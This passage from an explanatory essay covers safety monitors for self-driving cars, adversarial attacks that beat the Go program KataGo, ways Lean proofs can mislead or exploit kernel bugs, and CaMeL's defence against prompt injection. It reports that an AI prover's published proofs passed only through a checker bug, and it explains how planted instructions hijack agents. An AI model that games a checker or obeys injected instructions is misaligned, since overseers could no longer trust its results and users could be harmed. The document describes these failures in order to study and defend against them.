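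How often both errors occur together matters a great deal, and outputs that meet the paper's definition of independence could still be wrong at the same time. The paper counts two outputs as independent if neither feeds into the other, even if both come from the same camera image. In the tests, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Glare that hides a parked car from such a network might also hide the lane markings beside it.

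The researchers tested each setup ten times in simulation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Setup | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | No collisions | 7 routes completed |

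When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither car with a safety layer finished its route, because each run ended when the car stopped. TransFuser++ has no input for safety constraints, so the researchers tested replanning with a different planner in another simulator. In that test, the car got past the obstacle and completed 29 of 39 routes. The researchers have not yet tested both directions together in one car.

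### False alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor checks the road so often that even a very low error rate causes frequent false alarms. Suppose it checks ten times a second and wrongly orders an emergency stop once in a million checks. The car would then make a false stop about every 28 hours of driving, or every 830 miles at an average of 30 mph. The earlier braking example assumed a real emergency once every thousand miles, so false stops would be more frequent than real emergencies.

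Uber's one-second delay was an attempt to solve this problem. Checking again filters out brief errors, but the monitor then has to start earlier, or the delay will use up the distance the fallback needs. Slowing down gently at the first sign of trouble, as Synergistic Simplex does for obstacles in the next lane, gains time to check with less disruption to the people in the car.

False stops can also cause crashes. If a car brakes hard from 20 m/s and the driver behind takes a second to react, the second car travels 20 metres before it starts to slow. If it then brakes as hard as the first car, the two will collide unless the gap was at least 20 metres. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which its test cars were driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

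Even a stop that harms nobody may leave the car somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Bansal and colleagues assume that from every permitted state, the safety layer has an action that leads to another permitted state. Braking satisfies this assumption if the only danger is a stationary obstacle ahead, but not if the stopped car is itself in danger. A fallback for motorways would have to pull over, so it would need to detect the hard shoulder and the traffic beside and behind the car. Each of these abilities makes the fallback harder to verify. The pendulum has the same problem, because it can't be switched off safely and its fallback must keep balancing it.

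A monitor also guards only against the dangers in its specification. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty orders that did not necessarily lead to collisions, such as driving through a restricted area or skipping a required stop. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the car completed 73%. With another safety filter, which intervened about 50 times per run, it completed only 40%.

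### Failures with a shared cause

A backup is most useful when it fails at different times from the main system. Lidar doesn't need daylight, and in Tempe it detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, whereas she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. A lidar monitor can therefore protect a car at night when its main network relies on cameras, but both may fail in heavy fog.

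Sharing a sensor removes much of this benefit. The rover's network and its monitor both used distances from the same lidar, so both would have missed an object that the lidar could not detect. Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex assume that the sensors work and that the brakes respond. These parts belong to the trusted base, and a better network does not protect against their failure.

The computer can be another shared cause of failure. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety software on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into virtual machines. The network's side of the rover had internet access, but the safety side did not. Sharing a chip saves space and power compared with using two computers, but it adds the hypervisor and the chip to the trusted base. They also found that dividing the sensors and ports between the two sides made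 the rover much harder to design and debug.

### End-to-end driving or separate layers

Some developers want to remove the hand-written rules that determine how a car responds to what it detects. An *end-to-end* system, such as TransFuser++, uses one network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands or a planned path.

The Tempe crash is an argument for end-to-end networks. Uber's rules reduced everything the sensors had recorded about the woman to a single label, then discarded her earlier positions when the label changed. An end-to-end network can slow the car without first assigning a label. If its training data include people crossing the road away from crosswalks, it may learn to account for them even if no engineer thought of that case.

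After the Uber crash, investigators could identify the rules that had failed, and the company could rewrite them. An end-to-end network may have no such rules. Developers can retrain it with added examples of similar crossings, but they can't read the retrained network to confirm that they have fixed the fault.

A separate safety layer can be used with any of these designs. Simplex treats the main driving system as untrusted, so that system can be a single network, a set of modules or a human driver. An end-to-end network may still be harder to combine with a safety layer. TransFuser++, for example, has no input for constraints, so the layer can stop the car when a plan is unsafe but can't make the network produce a better one.

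The NTSB's findings support having more than one layer of protection. The agency concluded that the risk from an experimental driving system's limitations depends on the backups around it, and that Uber had removed one backup by switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. These findings concern an immature system with an inattentive human operator, so they do not settle whether a much better driving system would still benefit from a backup.

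Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how its errors compare with the network's. Suppose the network misses a serious hazard once every million kilometres, and the monitor catches 90% of these misses. The monitor also makes a false emergency stop every 100,000 kilometres, and one in twenty of these stops causes a rear-end collision. Over ten million kilometres, the monitor prevents nine crashes and causes five. If the network improves and misses only a tenth as many hazards, the same monitor prevents about one crash and still causes five. It may still be worth having if the crash it prevents would have killed a pedestrian and the five it causes only dent bumpers. But developers would have a strong reason to reduce its false alarms or limit how hard it can brake.

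To make this comparison for a real car, developers need to measure false stops at the speeds and in the traffic where it will drive. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not led to more false alarms. At the time, it was testing its cars on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

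## Go programs: readable search guided by a learned evaluation

In the strongest Go programs, readable code chooses every move based on scores from a neural network. This differs from a car with a Simplex backup, where readable code takes over only when the learned driver is no longer driving safely.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can apply these rules without error, but it has to estimate which move is best because there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to play out every continuation.

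### How the program chooses a move

The usual design comes from AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000, using its network to direct the search to the most promising ones.

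Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, used a similar design for KataGo, an open-source Go program. For any position, KataGo's network outputs a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a score for the position as a whole. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest priority, according to the formula below.
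2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it. If the game is over at that point, it uses the actual result instead of the network's score.
3. It updates the average score of every move along the path.

One such pass is a *visit*. After a set number of visits, the program normally plays the move it has visited most often. The priority of a move m is

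priority(m) = V(m) + k · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

- V(m) is the average score of the positions examined so far after move m. In the example below, it runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).
- P(m) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- n(m) is the number of visits to this move so far.
- N is the number of visits to all the candidate moves together.
- k is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. In KataGo it is 1.1.

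V(m) favours moves that have scored well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rated as promising but the program has rarely visited. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the scores, so it searches for the replies that are worst for itself. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) still uses essentially the same formula.

### One wrong score

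Suppose KataGo has three candidate moves. Move A is certain to lose because it lets the opponent capture a large group later, but the network gives +0.9 to every position the search examines after A. It correctly scores B and C at +0.4 and +0.2.

After ten visits, two of them to A, the priority of A is 0.9 + 1.1 × 0.2 × √10 / (1 + 2) = 1.13. With five visits to B and three to C, their priorities are 0.69 and 0.46, so the next visit goes to A. After 1,000 visits, the totals are roughly as follows:

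| Move | Probability P | Network's score | Correct score | Visits with the network's scores | Visits with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.9 | −1 | 953 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 33 | 949 |
| C | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 14 | 47 |

KataGo plays A and loses, although every readable step worked as designed. The search looks for high scores, so it favours moves that the network overrates. Training against a learned score favours overrated outputs in a similar way. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves play only if the network's scores are accurate enough.

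KataGo's readable search code puts only legal moves in the tree, so even a terrible network can't cause an illegal one. But there is no quick, exact test for whether a move wins, as there is for whether a mathematical proof is valid.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz divided neurosymbolic systems into five categories in a 2020 lecture, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises. AlphaZero is one of his examples of Symbolic[Neuro], the category in which a symbolic problem solver uses a neural network to recognise patterns.

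### Programs trained to beat KataGo

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to find its weaknesses. These attackers played as ordinary opponents during a game. In training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

Each attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It used a tree search similar to KataGo's, but predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The researchers trained the attacker only on its own moves, so it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker won often enough.

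The first attacker exploited how Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even trapped ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, which let the attacker pass too and win on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The researchers stopped this with a hard-coded rule against passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

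They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99%, and often this estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

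| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

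The attackers were poor Go players in general, and human amateurs beat them, but people could copy the ring strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

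### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against a network using 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

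In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board in small neighbourhoods, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that this local analysis might be why KataGo misjudges large rings. They trained the transformer from scratch through self-play, and with enough search it played at the level of top professionals.

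Each time, they then trained new attackers against the finished defence:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
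| Same network | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. They estimate that the December 2023 network surpasses human players with just 64 visits, so all these attacks beat very strong opponents.

The defences helped in some ways. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and new attackers needed more computing power to beat it at high visit counts. But training the attackers for those rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

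The transformer's defeats show that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The original attacker, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two types on positions from 24 of the original attacker's games. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable.

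They consider self-play a likely cause. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, saying that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so its network has too few examples to learn from. Rings also vary in many ways, including their size, the empty space they enclose, and whether the stones inside can survive. What the network learns about some combinations of these features carries over poorly to others, and an attacker needs only one or two that work. This variety also makes the weakness hard to fix with a hand-written rule like the one about passing.

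### Why more search helped only partly

In the example with three moves, KataGo's search could still show that move A loses. If the search reached the capture, the score there would be very low. Because the search favors strong replies by the opponent, later visits would follow the same line more often. The average score of A would then fall below that of B, and KataGo would play B.

The search has trouble getting that far. If there are three plausible moves at every turn, examining every line six moves deep takes about 1,100 positions. Ten moves take about 89,000 and fifteen take 21.5 million, more than twice KataGo's largest budget in the experiments. A real search doesn't spread its visits evenly, so it looks much further ahead along some lines. But it chooses those lines with the same network. If the network scores every position before the capture as good for KataGo, the moves that lead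 to the capture look bad for the opponent, so the search rarely follows them.

More search therefore corrects errors whose consequences come soon, but is much less effective against those whose consequences appear only many moves later. The "gift" attack in the table exploits an error with quick consequences. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions makes this illegal. KataGo's developer found that the network's outputs in these positions hardly depend on which version of the rule is in force. The search, however, applies the rule exactly and has to look only two or three moves ahead to find the problem, so the attack becomes less effective at high visit counts. Some ring attacks still work at 65,536 visits, because the network's score can remain wrong until just before the capture.

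### How much the defeats matter

KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary games. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favor. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of that handicap at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin planned to avoid fights and protect the early lead, so the match did not test the ring weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their results do not show how easily a new attacker would beat the KataGo of 2026.

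Researchers also still rely on KataGo to evaluate positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will control each point on the board to measure how tense a position is.

A hostile opponent is an unusually severe test. The ring attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A weakness that stays hidden during three years of heavy use causes few failures in that use. Most machines, such as a camera that reads taxiway markings, also face no opponent who looks for their worst inputs. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

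But in other respects Go should be an easy case for robustness. Tseng and colleagues point out that, on average, the programs play far better than people, and that an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary strength, since the aim is to beat any opponent.

The weakness matters more in practice when an opponent can choose the positions. Someone who uses KataGo to review tournament games will rarely see a ring, but a bot that plays strangers online may face one as soon as an opponent has read about the attack.

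## Proof assistants: an untrusted AI whose every answer is checked

A mathematical proof written in a formal language can be checked quickly and exactly, unlike the claim that a Go move wins. A small program called a *kernel* checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. The proof can come from an opaque neural network because the kernel checks only the proof itself. Much current work on AI-written proofs relies on Lean, the proof assistant used for the emergency braking system's guarantees.

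### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

This two-line theorem is a complete Lean file:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 :=
  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The second line is the proof, `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself. Lean treats a statement as a *type*, a description of what would count as a proof of it. The kernel works out which statement the second line proves and compares it with the one in the first line.

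Here the kernel has to check that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from zero, and addition by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, which is 4, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the first line had 5 instead of 4, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject the proof.

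Longer proofs work the same way. Each step applies an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, and the kernel checks that the step is valid. People and AI models usually write shorter instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into the full proof. Bugs in those parts don't endanger the result, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

### What remains in the trusted base

The neural network is outside the trusted base, but four other things are in it:

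- The kernel must accept only valid proofs.
- The axioms must not contradict each other. Lean has three standard ones, including the axiom of choice.
- The surrounding tools must give the kernel the right proof and report its verdict correctly.
- The formal statement must mean what its readers think it means.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the difference with six misleading files that all pass an ordinary Lean build. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime.

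| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adding "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses |
| Leaving a placeholder instead of a proof | The same list |
| Switching off the kernel's check | Running the kernel again on the stored proof |
| Using a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| Redefining the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| Defining "prime" so that it includes 1 | Reading the definition |

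The last three files contain valid proofs of true statements, so no kernel can reject them. For instance, 2 + 2 = 5 is true in a system whose only number is 0, because both sides equal 0.

An AI-written file can also do damage before the kernel checks it, because building a Lean project runs code in the project. A tool named comparator guards against this. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Comparator then runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox and confirms that the proof establishes the person's statement using only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

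### Certificates, and claims that lack them

The idea is older than AI provers. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, a method for running programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the host computer's safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The host checks the proof once, before running the program, so it doesn't need to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

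*Certifying algorithms* apply the same principle to ordinary calculations. They output each answer with a *certificate*, evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program must fit a school's exams into two time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. If this is possible, the certificate is the timetable. If not, the certificate can be an odd number of exams arranged in a ring so that each shares a pupil with the next. The slots would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of exams.

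Checking an answer takes less computation than finding one when there are many possible answers but each is quick to test. If a proof has 20 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10²⁰ candidates, but checking one takes only 20 steps. A better network shortens the search but doesn't change how each proof is checked.

This advantage shrinks when the certificate is enormous. With three exam slots instead of two, a timetable still certifies a "yes", but nobody knows a short certificate for every "no". For a "no", the program may have to show that each of a vast number of arrangements fails. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a different problem, about splitting whole numbers into two groups, with a computer proof of about 200 terabytes. Lean can shorten long calculations by running compiled code and accepting the output, but this adds the entire compiler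 to the trusted base.

For other claims, no general method of certification can exist. An attacker can certify that a program is insecure by giving one input that breaks it. The defender claims that no such input exists, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Logicians call the attacker's claim Σ₁ and the defender's Π₁, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026), which takes its title from this notation, discusses both. A defender can sometimes prove safety by finding an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step of the program and rules out a violation. But Alan Turing's work on undecidability implies that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

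Kang and Kim prove that adding a neural network to suggest candidates doesn't remove this limit, however good the network is. If the search for a proof stops after a fixed amount of effort, it will miss proofs of infinitely many provable statements, so users can trust the AI when the kernel accepts its proof, but not when it says there is no proof.

### From olympiad problems to open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined Lean with a search based on AlphaZero's. A network proposed proof steps, Lean checked them, and the network learned from proofs that passed. After people translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the six, taking up to three days on some.

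Two years later, AI models were settling famous open problems. One result in July 2026 was so easy to check that it did not need a kernel. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuted the 1939 Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample announced in 216 characters. The conjecture was that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. A map that sends two different points to the same place can't be reversed, so readers could check the counterexample with algebra.

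Most theorems need longer certificates. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in just under two weeks in August. The proof follows Andrew Wiles's argument from the 1990s, but it contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. Nobody has to read them all to trust the result, because comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The check still required a large computer. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how its author's computer ran out of memory, so the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

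In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 2 December, Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. This concerns *Hilbert spaces*, which extend the ordinary geometry of lengths and angles to infinitely many dimensions. An *invariant subspace* is one that a transformation maps into itself, such as the axis of a rotation in three-dimensional space. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a well-behaved kind of transformation, has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space, and Claude constructed an operator that has none.

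The Lean files for this proof total 3,753 lines. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check in which the auditors rebuilt the proof on their own computer. Three different kernels accepted it, and the auditors found that it used only the three standard axioms.

The auditors also checked the theorem's statement, because a small change would have made it an old result. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without invariant subspaces in *Banach spaces*, a broader class where angles need not be defined. The auditors expanded every definition to confirm that the new theorem is about Hilbert spaces. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, the proof no longer passed. Claude's theorem shows that two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo,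 contain errors. Both argue that every operator on such a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

### Bugs in the kernel and the tools

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

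Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but overlooked a different kind of error, and the disproof put that error in the part the official kernel skipped. An attacker can use such a bug to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but the disproof passed a version from a week earlier.

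Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel does too much and doubts the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Because the researcher was deliberately searching for bugs, this shows that a second kernel can help but not how often it would in ordinary use.

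Other failures bypass the kernel. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed that a bug in a function that cuts up text made Lean's editor display its "checked" marks beside a nonsense proof.

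Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. The DeepSeek case shows that a prover can exploit a bug without intending to. Training that rewards every proof the checker accepts also rewards proofs that pass because of a bug.

Since October, Lean has included four additional kernels and a command that runs them all on a project. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, singles out con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. A second version, written in the programming language Rust, protects against bugs in Lean's compiler. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the present method will not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines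 that some Lean users propose.

Con-leche's own proof depends on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Xena Project gives a Lean version that doesn't require a, b and c to be positive. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

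People would notice that mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention an AI system called Aristotle that solved one of Paul Erdős's problems this way. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

They also ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of problems for testing AI provers. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions, in which dividing by zero gives zero and, with whole numbers, subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero. A warning doesn't always mean an error, but the checks certified a defect in 398 cases, such as a statement with a counterexample. The versions overlap, so these numbers don't give an error rate. In one widely used collection of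 488 problems, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 that were impossible to prove as written.

A correct formal theorem may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and the Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the files covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume they did.

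Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem still holds, but the check is no evidence that the written proof is valid.

An expert can often check in minutes whether a short formal statement means what was intended. But a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. When the Xena Project post appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they were correct was that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

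AI can help with the review, although it raises many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems. The model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, regularly runs AI provers on its statements, partly because a surprisingly easy proof can reveal a mistake.

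### Software with proofs

For software, the formal statement is a specification of the program, and the proof shows that the program meets it. Before AI could write such proofs, people had verified the CompCert C compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applied the method to software not designed for verification. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. An AI model, Opus 5.5, translated its functions into Lean line by line, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only when an agent that had not written it accepted the work.

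By November, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16% of CPython. The share was 35% for the built-in types and 10% for the interpreter's core. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. To write the proofs, the agents had to work out what each function does in cases the manual leaves vague, such as when an object changes a dictionary while that dictionary is being searched.

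The theorems are about the Lean copies. Only tests and the second agent's review connect those copies to the program people run, so that part of the argument is empirical.

Proofs about a program also don't cover the software beneath it. A post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs that automated testing of lean-zip, a verified library for compressed files, found. One was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program. A crafted file of 156 bytes could make the runtime write past the end of its memory. The other was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which used the file size given in the archive without checking it, so an attacker could make the program fail. Nobody had written a specification for that code, so the bug didn't make any theorem false.

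A specification can also be incomplete. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, as in Sha's sorting example.

Someone who knows what the program is for has to notice such gaps, and that person may not be able to read Lean. A second AI model can translate the specification into plain English, but it may misread the same line that the first model misread. Engineers can also test the specification with deliberately wrong programs, much as the auditors of the invariant subspace proof tested an altered theorem. If the specification accepts the program that returns an empty list, it needs another condition. This method finds only the gaps that someone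 thinks to test. It also requires a formal specification, and nobody has one for recognising a pushchair in a camera image.

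## Language-model agents: a planner confined by an interpreter

Nobody has a formal specification for a good email assistant, but some rules are easy to write, such as never sending a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), enforces such rules with ordinary code around two language models.

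CaMeL is meant for *agents*, language models connected to tools that can read files, send emails or transfer money. These models have billions of parameters, and their inputs and outputs are mostly free text. They are small only in the sense that the code around them limits which actions their outputs can cause.

### Instructions hidden in data

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will process, such as a web page or an email. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) attributes the problem to models receiving the user's request and the attacker's email in a single stream of text. There is no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream but not in another.

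Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attacker can also try more than once. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand would succeed would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. CaMeL's designers therefore assume that some planted instructions will work on a model, and limit their effects.

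### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A large model, the *planner*, receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
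2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second model, the *quarantined model*, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planner never receives it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a written policy for that tool.

In simplified form, the program might be:

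```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did he want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

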